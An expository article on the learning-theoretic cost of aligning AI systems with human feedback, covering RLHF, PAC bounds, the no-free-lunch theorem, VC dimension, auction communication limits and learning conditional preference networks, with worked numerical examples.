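# How much human feedback alignment needs as the number of tasks grows

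## What is being learned, and what counts as a task?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people want it to. A common approach is to train the system on human feedback, in which people judge what it produces or show it what it should have produced. Giving feedback takes time, and a general-purpose system may encounter far more situations than people could judge, so its designers depend on a limited amount of feedback carrying over to cases nobody looked at. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computation learning requires, can be used to study how much feedback this takes and what must be true of human preferences for it to work at all.

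Suppose an assistant receives a request and two candidate replies, and must pick the reply its user would think better. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) analyse almost the same arrangement in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. In their setup, a language model drafts several replies and a separately learned rule selects one, leaving the model unchanged.

### Rewards, comparisons and demonstrations

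The assistant chooses between replies using a reward function, which assigns a number r(x, y) to reply y for request x. It picks the reply with the higher number. Nobody knows how to write this function down. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want from a task, and propose learning the function from users' feedback instead.

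That feedback may be a comparison, in which a person picks the better of two replies, or a demonstration, in which the person writes the reply the assistant should have given. A demonstration requires someone who can do the task, while a comparison requires only someone who can recognise good work. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks recognising good work is easier than producing it. They concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer takes about as much knowledge as giving one.

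Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgments into behaviour. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the steps used for InstructGPT, an instruction-following model from OpenAI. The developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text. They take requests from a stored collection, have existing models write several replies to each, and ask a person to rank the replies. They then fit a reward model, a network that estimates r(x, y), to these rankings. Finally, they train the language model, by trial and error, to write replies that the reward model scores highly.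 This reduces the human feedback needed because the reward model can score replies that no person has read.

People waver, though, and a theory of comparisons has to allow for it. The usual device is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

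With no gap, the person is equally likely to prefer either reply. With a gap of 1, the chance that the person prefers the better reply is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The chance rises to 88% with a gap of 2 and 98% with a gap of 4. At a gap of 1, a single answer is therefore wrong more than a quarter of the time, and even the majority of five independent answers is wrong about one time in eight. Adding 10 to the reward of every reply to a request changes none of these chances, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level.

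*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. A figure of 73% might describe one person who wavers, or a population in which 73% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The formula does not distinguish between these cases. Collecting more answers also does not remove every error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. More answers from that labeller would make the estimate more precise but leave it centred on the wrong value.

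### Many situations, or many objectives

An assistant "for many tasks" might be one that handles many different requests or one that serves many different goals, and how much human feedback it needs depends heavily on which we mean.

A situation is one concrete input, here a request with its two replies, and D is the number of distinct situations. D grows exponentially with the length of the input, so it is enormous for any system that reads free text. An objective is one separate thing that people want, with its own reward function, and M is the number of objectives.

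Suppose first that the user cares only about correctness and brevity, and that the assistant can measure both. The reward is then a weighted sum, r = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × brevity, and the only unknown is how much correctness the user would give up for a shorter reply. A few hundred comparisons might be enough to estimate that ratio fairly well. The assistant could then choose between two replies to a question about tax law or bicycle repair without any more human feedback. The ratio is the same whether D is ten thousand or 10¹⁰⁰.

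This supposition matters a great deal. If the user's verdict on each request were unrelated to the verdicts on the others, the assistant could learn nothing about one from another and would need D comparisons. The difference between these outcomes comes from the structure of the preferences, which cannot be determined from the size of D.

Suppose the user also wants the assistant to protect other people's privacy, but none of the earlier comparisons touched on it. The reward function learned so far gives the highest score to a reply that reveals a neighbour's diagnosis correctly and in five words, and further comparisons about correctness and brevity will never change that. Somebody has to give feedback about privacy. If each objective takes 200 comparisons and the objectives have nothing in common, five objectives take 1,000 and fifty take 10,000, regardless of D. Related objectives could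 need fewer comparisons, since feedback about one also gives some information about another.

The literature does not distinguish "task" from "objective". Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, uses "tasks" for the M objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. Each objective has its own space of possible states, whose size is D. In the extreme case he describes, M grows in proportion to D, so new situations keep bringing new objectives. The distinction between tasks and objectives then disappears, and a feedback requirement proportional to M becomes exponential in the length of the input. Ordinary preferences carry over between situations, so someone who objects to an invented citation in an essay on Rome will also object to one in an essay on Carthage. But M could still grow with the number of situations, though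 more slowly than in the extreme case, since each special rule that people add for medical advice or for child users makes it a little larger.

### What a PAC guarantee covers

Learning theorists usually state what they want from a learner in a form that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys the work that followed. Let P be the probability distribution from which situations come, f(s) the reply that is in fact better in situation s, and h the rule that the assistant has learned. The error of h is the chance that it picks wrongly in a situation freshly drawn from P:

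err(h) = Pr[h(s) ≠ f(s)], with s drawn from P.

The learning is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if

Pr[err(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where this second probability concerns the luck of the draw in collecting the training examples. The number ε is the error that the designers will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, imagine a hundred teams that each collect their own examples and train their own assistant. On average at least ninety-nine of them end up with an assistant that picks wrongly in no more than 5% of situations.

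The learner needs both tolerances. It needs room for some error because ruling out the last error might require seeing every situation, if only to exclude what Servedio calls "corner cases". It needs room for some chance of failure because any random sample may be badly unrepresentative. The learner also needs some restriction on what f could be, because if a fresh coin toss decided each label, past labels would be useless for predicting the next. Theorists express this restriction as a hypothesis class, the set of preference rules the learner considers possible.

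The sample complexity n is the smallest number of randomly drawn, labelled examples needed to guarantee error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ (*PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, 2025). Query complexity is the number of questions needed by a learner that chooses what to ask. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes one such setting, in which the learner receives random examples and can also submit any input and get back its correct label. Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, notes that some classes of rules are efficiently learnable with queries but not without them.

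Labellers are inconsistent, which complicates the definition slightly. In the assistant's case, f(s) is the reply with the higher reward, which may not be the one a labeller chose. If error were measured against individual answers, no rule could get below 27% on pairs with a reward gap of 1. Skalse explains that theorists who do measure against noisy labels require only that the learned rule's error come within ε of that of the best rule in the class.

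Hanneke and colleagues apply the same standard to choosing among many drafts. They treat each reply as good or bad, and assume that the drafting model writes a good one with probability at least γ. Then (1/γ) × ln(1/ε) drafts suffice for at least one to be good with probability 1 − ε. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 47 drafts. A machine can produce that many with little compute, but learning to recognise a good one requires human labels.

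Error here is an average over P, so an assistant can meet the guarantee and still fail every request of a rare type. Suppose ε is 0.01 and one request in 100,000 asks which of two drug combinations is safe to take. Getting every such request wrong adds only 0.00001 to the assistant's error, a thousandth of what the guarantee allows. At a million requests a day, that is ten dangerous answers daily. The training data would probably not reveal the problem, since a random sample of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of containing any of this type.

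Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, a human may drift a little to either side, and a model can improve its average score by predicting that harmless drift more accurately. A rare hazard barely affects the average, even if the model assigns a 50% probability to driving into it. The model with the better score can therefore be much more dangerous, and this can happen even when the learner has found the best rule for its score. They propose making hazard avoidance a separate requirement with its own loss function, its own distribution concentrated on hazards, and its own threshold for acceptable loss. In the terms used here, they turn a neglected part of D into an objective, which increases M.

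The distribution P must also stay fixed, because the guarantee applies only to new situations drawn from the distribution that supplied the examples. Servedio compares a learner outside that distribution to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. RLHF makes this condition hard to meet because training changes the model's replies. Even if the requests still come from the same source, the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the text that people compared.

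### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the worst case

An upper bound on n is a proof that some method reaches error ε with confidence 1 − δ from n examples, for every f in the hypothesis class and every distribution allowed by the theorem. Fewer examples may be enough, and the bound no longer applies if an assumption fails. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound for comparisons, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the data cover the relevant replies well enough. The number of comparisons in their bound depends on d but not on the number of possible requests, which makes the weighted-sum example above rigorous. Their bound is for a method that marks down replies poorly represented in the data. They also show that a simpler method, which fits the most likely reward function and always picks the reply that function scores highest, can fail badly on some problems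 however many comparisons it has.

A lower bound, by contrast, means that for any method there is at least one target and one distribution for which that method needs at least n examples. Nayebi's theorems have this form, but they concern communication instead of examples. They show that there are objectives, state spaces and prior beliefs for which every protocol needs an amount of communication that grows in proportion to M. He assumes that agents have perfect rationality and unlimited computing power, and argues that real settings can only be harder. That follows for the objectives he constructs. But a developer with five particular objectives can't use the theorem to determine how much communication they require, because those five may be much easier than the ones in the proof.

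Worst-case statements of this kind can be very far from practice. Skalse points out that the standard bounds for neural networks require much more data than networks turn out to need, and that they increase with network size even though larger networks usually do better. The theorems are correct, but they cover every function a network could express, including functions nobody will ever want it to learn. The distribution P can be just as unrealistic. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) construct a class of rules that requires exponentially many examples if P can be any distribution, but only polynomially many if some efficient process could generate the situations. They conclude that lower bounds that ignore this can be "overly pessimistic".

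A lower bound still rules out any method that succeeds with less feedback on every problem in the class. If a method does succeed with less, it relies on a condition that the theorem does not assume, such as a narrower set of possible preferences or a better-behaved distribution, and it is fair to ask which.

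## Why can people not be asked about every situation?

### Counting the questions

Suppose forty yes-or-no features capture everything that matters about a situation, such as whether the user is a child, whether the request concerns medicine, or whether the first reply is the longer one. Each feature doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2^40 situations, or about 1.1 trillion. A person who spent ten seconds on each, without stopping, would need about 350,000 years.

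If the work were shared, about 1.5 million people, each working 2,000 hours a year, could finish it in one year. Each ten additional features multiply the work by 1,024, so fifty features would occupy some 1.6 billion people for a year, and sixty would occupy 1.6 trillion. Forty yes-or-no features are also a very small description, equal in size to the forty bits a computer normally uses to store five characters of plain English text.

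This count allows for one comparison in each situation, but ranking four replies can require at least five, even if every answer is free of error. Four replies can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so q comparisons can distinguish at most 2^q orders, and four comparisons can distinguish only 16. Five are enough. The person compares the replies in two pairs, then compares the two winners to find the best reply. The order of the two replies in the other pair is already known, so two more comparisons are enough to place the remaining reply among them. Ranking four replies in each of the 2^40 situations would therefore take about 1.7 million years.

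The limit of four replies is arbitrary, because a language model could write an astronomical number of different replies. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats alignment as a kind of election in which the replies are the candidates, and notes that nobody can list them all. In the paper's model, each person answers only a few questions.

### Why some answers say nothing about the rest

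The no-free-lunch theorem shows that labels for some situations settle nothing about the others unless the learner assumes something about how they relate.

Suppose there are D equally likely situations, each with two replies, one better than the other. A preference rule f specifies which reply is better in every situation, so there are 2^D possible rules. We call the preferences arbitrary if all these rules are equally likely, as if a fair coin toss decided the better reply in each situation. A learner sees which reply is better in half of the situations and must then choose a reply in all of them.

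Take any situation s in the unlabelled half. Pair each rule f with the rule f′ that agrees with f everywhere except at s. Both rules produce the same labels on the labelled half, so the learner sees the same data under either and gives the same answer for s. That answer is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The two rules are equally likely, so the learner errs at s with probability 1/2. This is true of every unlabelled situation, and those are half of the total. Even if the learner makes no mistakes on the labelled half,

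E[err(h)] ≥ ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 1/4.

Suppose there are four situations, and the learner knows the answers to the first two and guesses "left" for the other two. The true answers could be left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right, so the learner makes 0, 1, 1 or 2 mistakes. That averages one mistake across the four situations. Every other guess has the same average.

The proof holds however much computing power the learner has and however it chose which half to ask about. More generally, if people label a fraction q of the situations, the expected error is at least (1 − q)/2, so an error of 5% requires labels for 90% of them. In the forty-feature example, that would take more than 300,000 years of work. A million labels, a large dataset by ordinary standards, would leave the expected error less than a millionth below one half. Drawing situations at random is less efficient because some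 come up repeatedly. Reaching 5% then takes about 2.3 × D draws, more than the number of situations.

An average of at least 1/4 over all rules means that, for each learner, there is at least one rule on which its expected error is 1/4 or more. The usual textbook version of the theorem turns this into a statement about PAC learning. For any learner and any number of examples m smaller than D/2, there is a distribution P and a rule f such that, with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the examples,

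err(h) ≥ 1/8.

The fractions 1/8 and 1/7 follow from the lower bound of 1/4 on the average error. An error can never exceed 1, so if the chance of an error of 1/8 or more were below 1/7, the average error would be below (1/7) × 1 + (6/7) × (1/8) = 1/4. So with fewer than D/2 examples, no learner can guarantee an ε below 1/8 together with a δ below 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a formal version of the textbook proof that a computer can check step by step, so any dispute has to be about whether the theorem's assumption fits human preferences.

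Under the theorem, every rule f can still be learned by some learner, such as one that guesses f before seeing any data. But a learner without prior assumptions has no reason to favour that guess. For example, averaged over all 2^D rules, a learner that gives each new situation the same answer as the most similar labelled one does as well on unlabelled situations as a learner that always gives the opposite answer. The first seems more sensible only because we expect similar situations to call for similar answers, which is an assumption about f.

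Learning theorists measure how unrestricted a hypothesis class is by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The class of all rules on n yes-or-no features can label all 2^n situations in every possible way, so its VC dimension is 2^n, as Skalse notes. He also gives a lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples for a class of VC dimension d. With forty features and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 3.4 trillion examples, three times the number of situations. The bound can exceed the number of situations because it allows for the worst distribution, in which one situation comes up nearly all the time and most examples give the learner no new information.

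Hanneke and colleagues prove a corresponding result for choosing among a model's drafts. Their alignment dimension is the largest number of cases, each a request with two replies, for which the class of reward functions allows every combination of verdicts about which reply is good and which is bad. A class is learnable in their sense if and only if this dimension is finite. If the requests are unlimited and the rewards arbitrary, the dimension is infinite, and no fixed number of labelled examples is enough for every problem, even though the model writing the drafts already produces good replies fairly often.

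### One decision can need as many answers

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns a learner that must answer correctly across many situations. Making a single good decision might seem much easier, since most of people's preferences should be irrelevant to it. Economists studied this possibility in combinatorial auctions, where bidders can bid on bundles as well as single items. Governments have used such auctions to sell radio licences, because a licence for one region may be worth more to a company that also holds one for a neighbouring region.

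L items can form 2^L − 1 non-empty bundles, and a bidder may value each one differently. For thirty items, a full list of one bidder's values has more than a billion entries. Auction designers hoped to avoid collecting such lists by asking about a few bundles at a time. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that if valuations are unrestricted, no series of questions can always find the allocation that maximizes the bidders' total value using less communication than one bidder's full list would take. The result holds even if every bidder answers truthfully.

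Nisan and Segal's proof uses prices. Each bidder has a personal price list covering every bundle. The lists support an allocation if, at those prices, no bidder would gain by switching to another bundle and no other allocation would bring the seller more money. Nisan and Segal show that any exchange of messages that establishes the best allocation also reveals a set of supporting prices, even if nobody mentions prices or ever pays them. In a survey chapter, Segal presents this result as a formal version of the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices summarise scattered knowledge too vast to send to a central planner. One price per good is enough in the simplest markets, but with bundles the list of prices can be as long as the list of preferences it was supposed to summarise.

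An auction of three licences, A, B and C, is enough to show why. Ann and Ben are the only bidders, and Ben values each bundle of licences at exactly what Ann would lose by giving it up if she held all three.

| Ann gets | Worth to Ann | Ben gets | Worth to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | A, B, C | 10 | 10 |
| A | 2 | B, C | 8 | 10 |
| B | 3 | A, C | 7 | 10 |
| C | 4 | A, B | 6 | 10 |
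| A, B | 7 | C | 3 | 10 |
| A, C | 6 | B | 4 | 10 |
| B, C | 8 | A | 2 | 10 |
| A, B, C | 10 | nothing | 0 | 10 |

All eight ways of dividing the licences are worth 10. Suppose a set of prices supports one of these divisions. That division brings the seller the most revenue. Because the total is fixed at 10, it also leaves Ann and Ben the smallest combined gain after paying. But each of them must gain at least as much from it as from any other division. Together, these conditions mean that each bidder's gain is the same in all eight rows. Ann gains nothing in the top row, where she receives and pays nothing, so she gains nothing in any row. Her price for each bundle therefore equals its value to her, and the supporting prices contain all seven of her values.

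An auctioneer who skipped one of these numbers could choose the worst division. Suppose the answers don't reveal whether Ann values A and C together at 7 or 6, or whether Ben values B at 4 or 3. Giving A and C to Ann and B to Ben is worth 11 if the true values are 7 and 4, which makes it the single best division, but it is worth 9 if they are 6 and 3, which makes it the single worst. The auctioneer hears the same answers in both cases, so cannot choose correctly in both.

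With forty items, the number of prices rises from seven to 2^40 − 1, the same 1.1 trillion as before. Even an approximate answer can require too much communication. With two bidders, selling all the items together to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. To guarantee more than half, the bidders must send at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items. For forty items, that is about 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal equate to 164 years of continuous typing. Faster computers wouldn't reduce the number of bits needed. In 2006, computers could already find the best allocation for hundreds of items once they had the bids, so the harder part in practice was learning the bidders' preferences.

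These are worst-case results, but Nisan and Segal also show that the average amount of communication is exponential for some probability distributions over valuations. They do not claim those distributions are realistic, and they allow that realistic ones may be easier. The difficulty also depends on weighing one person's preferences against another's. If Ann were the only bidder, she would get all three licences without being asked anything. The bound is therefore most relevant to a system that divides things among people, such as shifts, rooms or a budget.

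### Getting only the common situations right

An assistant doesn't need to be right in every situation, and the proof that put the error at 1/4 counted all situations equally. Suppose instead that 1,000 common situations make up 95% of what users ask. One person could label them in under three hours. Even if preferences were arbitrary and the assistant guessed in all other situations, it would be wrong only 2.5% of the time. In general, with arbitrary preferences, the lowest achievable expected error is half the combined probability of the unlabelled situations. That error can be very small even when D is enormous, if a few situations account for most of the use.

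This answer works well for a system with a narrow range of inputs, such as one that sorts standard forms. It is less helpful for a system that reads free text, where a long request may never recur in the same words. Like any PAC guarantee, it also depends on the frequencies staying the same.

Some rare requests also have high stakes, such as the earlier question about drug combinations. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs a dollar, but one request in a million is dangerous, and a mistake on it costs ten million dollars. An assistant that guesses on the uncommon 5% of requests loses an average of about 2.5 cents per request from ordinary mistakes. If it also guesses on the dangerous requests, it loses another five dollars per request on average, two hundred times as much. The dangerous requests should therefore be labelled first, even though they are the least frequent.

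Developers could label a few dozen dangerous situations in an afternoon. But if the situations vary in thirty yes-or-no features that affect the right answer, there are about a billion of them, and labelling them all would take 340 years. The developers would also need a way to recognise a dangerous situation before anyone had judged it. If preferences are arbitrary, the no-free-lunch theorem applies to the dangerous situations just as it does to the whole task space.

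The assistant could also ask a person whenever it meets a new situation, but the number of questions would then grow with use instead of with D. At ten seconds each, a million new requests a day would keep about 350 people busy on eight-hour shifts, and a billion would need about 350,000. Some organisations could afford 350 people, and asking may be the right policy for rare, dangerous requests. But the assistant would have to recognise those requests, and users would have to wait for an answer. If it asked about every new situation, the assistant would only repeat decisions that people had already made.

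A few answers may still settle a great many situations. The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible rule, including one on which a user objects to invented citations on Mondays and welcomes them on Tuesdays. Almost all of the 2^D rules have no pattern, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than a list of their answers. Human preferences are surely more orderly, and Nisan and Segal likewise advise auction designers to look for restricted classes of preferences that need less communication. The arguments do rule out asking about every situation in a large task space. They also show that no method can guarantee generalisation from some of the answers without assuming something about how those answers relate to the rest.

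## What lets a limited number of answers settle the rest?

### Counting rules instead of situations

Suppose the designers of an assistant can write down a finite list of preference rules, and the user follows one of them. The list is the hypothesis class H, and |H| is the number of rules on it. The learner draws n situations at random, gets a correct answer from the user in each, and adopts any rule on the list that agrees with all n answers.

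Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule agrees with the user in one random situation with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees in all n with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). With ε = 0.05, a bad rule has less than a 1% chance of surviving 100 answers. But the list may contain a great many bad rules, and the learner could adopt any that survives. The chance that at least one survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

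Pr[some bad rule agrees with all n answers] ≤ |H| × e^(−εn).

The right-hand side is at most δ when

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of situations, D, does not appear in this bound. The number of rules, |H|, appears only through its logarithm, so squaring |H| doubles that term.

Take the forty yes-or-no features again, and suppose the user prefers the first reply exactly when certain features have certain values. For example, the first reply must cite a source, it must not be the longer one, and the user must be an adult. Logicians call such a rule a conjunction. It may require a feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3^40 conjunctions, or about 12 quintillion. With ε = δ = 0.05,

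n ≥ (40 × ln 3 + ln 20) / 0.05 ≈ 939.

One person could give 939 answers in under three hours, while answering for all 1.1 trillion situations would take 350,000 years. Eighty features would produce about 10^24 situations but raise the bound to only about 1,800 answers.

Finding a conjunction that fits the answers is also easy. The learner starts with eighty conditions, which require every feature to be both present and absent. For each situation in which the user preferred the first reply, it crosses off the conditions that the situation violates. The first such situation removes forty conditions. The learner ends up with the strictest conjunction that fits, so its only mistake is picking the second reply when the user would have preferred the first.

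Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million, for greater confidence, adds just over 200 answers. Reducing ε tenfold, for greater accuracy, multiplies the number of answers needed by ten. If the answers are inconsistent, the standard bound rises to 2 × (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / ε², or about 38,000 answers in the same example, and it guarantees only an error within ε of the best listed rule's error.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that the list of rules has to be restricted. If it included every possible rule on forty features, |H| would be 2^(2^40), and the first formula would require about 15 trillion answers.

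### Classes that are too large to count

The formula is useless for an infinite class, even a simple one. Suppose a user prefers the more cautious of two replies whenever a question concerns a dose above t milligrams. Since t could be any number, there are infinitely many possible rules, yet a few well-spread answers locate t quite closely. The VC dimension explains why, because it depends on the patterns of answers the rules can produce.

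A threshold rule can require caution at doses of both 10 and 20 milligrams, at neither, or only at 20, but never only at 10. The class of threshold rules can therefore label any single dose in both ways, but no pair of doses in all four ways. Learning theorists say that the class shatters one dose but not two, so its VC dimension is 1. If the user instead wanted caution only between two limits, the class would shatter two doses, giving it a VC dimension of 2. It would not shatter three, because no rule could require caution at the lowest and highest doses but not at the middle one.

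Conjunctions can shatter a larger set. Suppose there are three features and three situations, each missing a different feature. A conjunction that requires the first and third features rejects the two situations that lack one of them and accepts the other. The eight possible subsets of required features produce all eight possible labellings. The same construction with forty features shatters forty situations. Skalse notes that the VC dimension of a finite class is at most log₂|H|, since 2^d different labellings require at least 2^d rules. For conjunctions over forty features that maximum is 63, so their VC dimension is between 40 and 63. The VC dimension of all rules over the same features is 1.1 trillion.

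In Skalse's statement of the upper bound, a learner that picks any rule consistent with correct answers needs at most

k × (d × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples, where d is the VC dimension and k is a constant that is the same for every class. The lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) from the previous section also grows in proportion to d/ε, so the two differ by a constant and a logarithmic factor. A class is therefore PAC-learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The constants still leave a wide range. For the conjunctions with ε = 0.05, the lower bound is about 25 answers if d = 40, while the finite-class formula gives 939. The theory predicts how the cost grows much better than it predicts the cost itself.

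### Picking one good draft

Hanneke and colleagues apply the same idea to an assistant that picks one of several drafts. Besides the minimum chance γ of a good draft, they assume that requests come independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, that the language model writes k independent drafts for each request, and that the true reward function belongs to a known class. For every training request, the learner is told correctly whether each draft is good or bad.

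This feedback differs from RLHF comparisons because someone judges each draft separately and doesn't say which of two good drafts is better. It suits mathematics and programming, where software can often give the feedback instead of people by marking each answer right or wrong.

The theory turns each reward function into a rule for comparing two drafts. The rule picks the good draft if exactly one is good, and is undefined if both are good or both are bad. Because of these undefined cases, the rules form a "partial" comparison class, and the VC dimension of that class is the alignment dimension.

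A simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows why the comparison class matters more than the reward class. Suppose a language model has only two possible replies to any medical question. It can refer the user to a pharmacist, which is always acceptable, or recommend a dose, which is acceptable for some questions and not for others, with no pattern. Nobody can learn which new questions allow a dose recommendation, and the VC dimension of the reward class is infinite. The assistant can still choose a good draft whenever there is one, by picking the referral if any draft contains it. If none does, every draft recommends the dose, so all the drafts are equally good. The alignment dimension is 0, and the assistant needs no training data.

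A learner can still fail here if it fits a reward function to the data and then picks the draft with the highest score. On a new question, the fitted function might score both replies as good, and the learner might pick the bad one. In another example, the drafts range from cautious to bold, and the user accepts everything up to some point that varies unpredictably between requests. If any draft is good, the most cautious one is. But a function that scores drafts only as good or bad can't reliably identify that draft if the learner fixes the function before seeing the new drafts. A score that fell steadily with boldness would solve this example, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether real-valued rewards avoid the problem in general.

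Their own learner chooses drafts by tournament. During training, it takes one random pair of drafts from each request, discards pairs with equal verdicts, and learns to predict which draft is good in the remaining pairs. Given a new request, it compares every pair of drafts, awards a point to the winner of each pair, and picks a draft with the most points. Suppose there are G good drafts and B bad ones, with G at least 1, and the learner is right about every pair that contains one of each. Each good draft beats all B bad drafts, so it has at least B points. Each bad draft loses to every good one and can beat only the other bad ones, so it has at most B − 1 points. The learner therefore picks a good draft, regardless of how it judges pairs of two good drafts or two bad ones.

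This method can require a lot of training data. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the proof uses 53 drafts, which form 1,378 pairs. Half of the permitted error covers the chance that no draft is good. The other half must cover mistakes in all 1,378 pairs, so the learner may be wrong on only about one random pair in 276,000. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of training requests in the bound is proportional to (k²/ε) × (d + ln(1/δ)), where k is the number of drafts and d is the alignment dimension. In this example, k²/ε alone is about 281,000. The bound is finite, but Hanneke and colleagues do not claim it is the best possible.

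Every other method also needs a finite alignment dimension. The proof considers m training requests with k drafts each, and a class that shatters more than 4mk² pairs of drafts. A coin toss decides which draft in each pair is good. The training data contain drafts from at most mk of these pairs. With probability at least 3/4, all k drafts for a new request come from other pairs, and whichever one the learner picks is bad with probability 1/2. The expected error is therefore at least 3/8. If the alignment dimension is infinite, there are enough shattered pairs for this argument however large m and k are. The argument is essentially the no-free-lunch theorem restricted to the shattered pairs.

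These results do not yet cover ordinary human comparisons. Hanneke and colleagues list learning from preferences between two replies, with real-valued rewards, as an open problem.

### Preferences that depend on a few other things

Conjunctions are too simple for many ordinary preferences. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) describes a robot that chooses evening clothes for a woman named Susan. Her coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt and shoes each come in two versions, which makes 64 outfits. She prefers black jackets and trousers to white ones. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt if they don't. No conjunction can express this shirt rule. The best available, such as "red if both are black", is wrong for one of the four combinations of jacket and trousers. If all four are equally common, a learner limited to conjunctions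 will be wrong about the shirt at least 25% of the time, however many answers Susan gives.

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, can express Susan's rule. It gives each attribute a table of preferred values, which may depend on a few other attributes, called its parents. Each entry applies when everything else is equal. Susan's network has one rule for the jacket, one for the trousers and four for the shirt, whose parents are the jacket and the trousers. These six rules settle 96 comparisons between outfits that differ in a single garment. Chains of those comparisons settle others.

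The saving is much greater with forty attributes, which allow 1.1 trillion outcomes. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) considers networks whose dependencies form no loops. If each of n yes-or-no attributes has at most k parents, the network has at most (n − k) × 2^k + 2^k − 1 rules. The paper shows that the VC dimension of these networks is at least that number, and equals it when the number of parents is unlimited.

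| Most parents per attribute | Most rules for forty attributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 5 | 1,151 |
| 10 | 31,743 |
| 20 | 22,020,095 |
| 39 | 1,099,511,627,775 |

The number of outcomes is the same in every row. The cost depends on how many other attributes each preference depends on.

The finite-class formula gives an upper bound on the number of answers needed to learn a network in which each attribute has at most two parents. For each attribute, there are 741 possible pairs of parents and 16 ways to fill in a table with four entries, so there are at most (741 × 16)^40 networks. If the questions are random comparisons between outcomes that differ in one attribute, about 7,600 correct answers suffice for ε = δ = 0.05, or about 21 hours of work for one person.

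Koriche and Zanuttini study a learner that asks questions until it has identified the network exactly. It can ask whether one outcome is better than another (a membership query). It can also propose a whole network (an equivalence query), and then it either learns that the network is right or receives a counterexample, which is a comparison the network gets wrong. Susan's robot can make an equivalence query by laying out the outfit that its current network recommends. If the outfit is wrong, she changes one garment, which supplies the counterexample.

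The robot uses membership queries to find out what the shirt preference depends on. It starts with two outfits, one with which she preferred the red shirt and one with which she preferred the white. It then takes half of the other garments from the first outfit and the rest from the second, and asks which shirt she prefers with this mixture. Each answer halves the set of garments the robot has to search for a parent.

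This method needs at most |N| + 1 equivalence queries and e × ⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries, where e is the number of links from parents to children, |N| is the number of rules plus links, and n is the number of attributes. For Susan's network, that means at most nine equivalence queries and six membership queries. If the robot had to consider a thousand attributes and the same three mattered, the limit on equivalence queries would stay at nine, and the limit on membership queries would rise only to twenty.

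The robot cannot always rely on corrections alone. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that no learner can identify every acyclic CP-net with a polynomial number of equivalence queries without membership queries. In their proof, one preference depends on about log₂ n of the attributes, and an adversary picks counterexamples that each eliminate only a tiny fraction of the remaining candidates. The finite-class bound is consistent with this result because it assumes random examples and allows some error.

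Even with both kinds of query, some networks require every learner to make at least 0.415 times as many queries as the VC dimension. For forty attributes with up to two parents each, that is at least 65 queries. Koriche and Zanuttini used this relationship to argue that their method is close to optimal, but Alanazi and colleagues later found that the lower bound on the VC dimension in that argument was wrong for large numbers of parents, and the newer calculation replaces it.

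Acyclic CP-nets also cannot represent some simple preferences. If Susan wants her jacket and trousers to contrast, her preference for each garment depends on the other, which creates a cycle. Koriche and Zanuttini leave open how to learn networks with cycles. They also show that if the tables use a more compact notation and may be incomplete, learning a single table is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Their method assumes that the user never answers wrongly. For simpler networks, in which each attribute has at most one parent, Alanazi and colleagues adapt a method to handle some wrong or missing answers.

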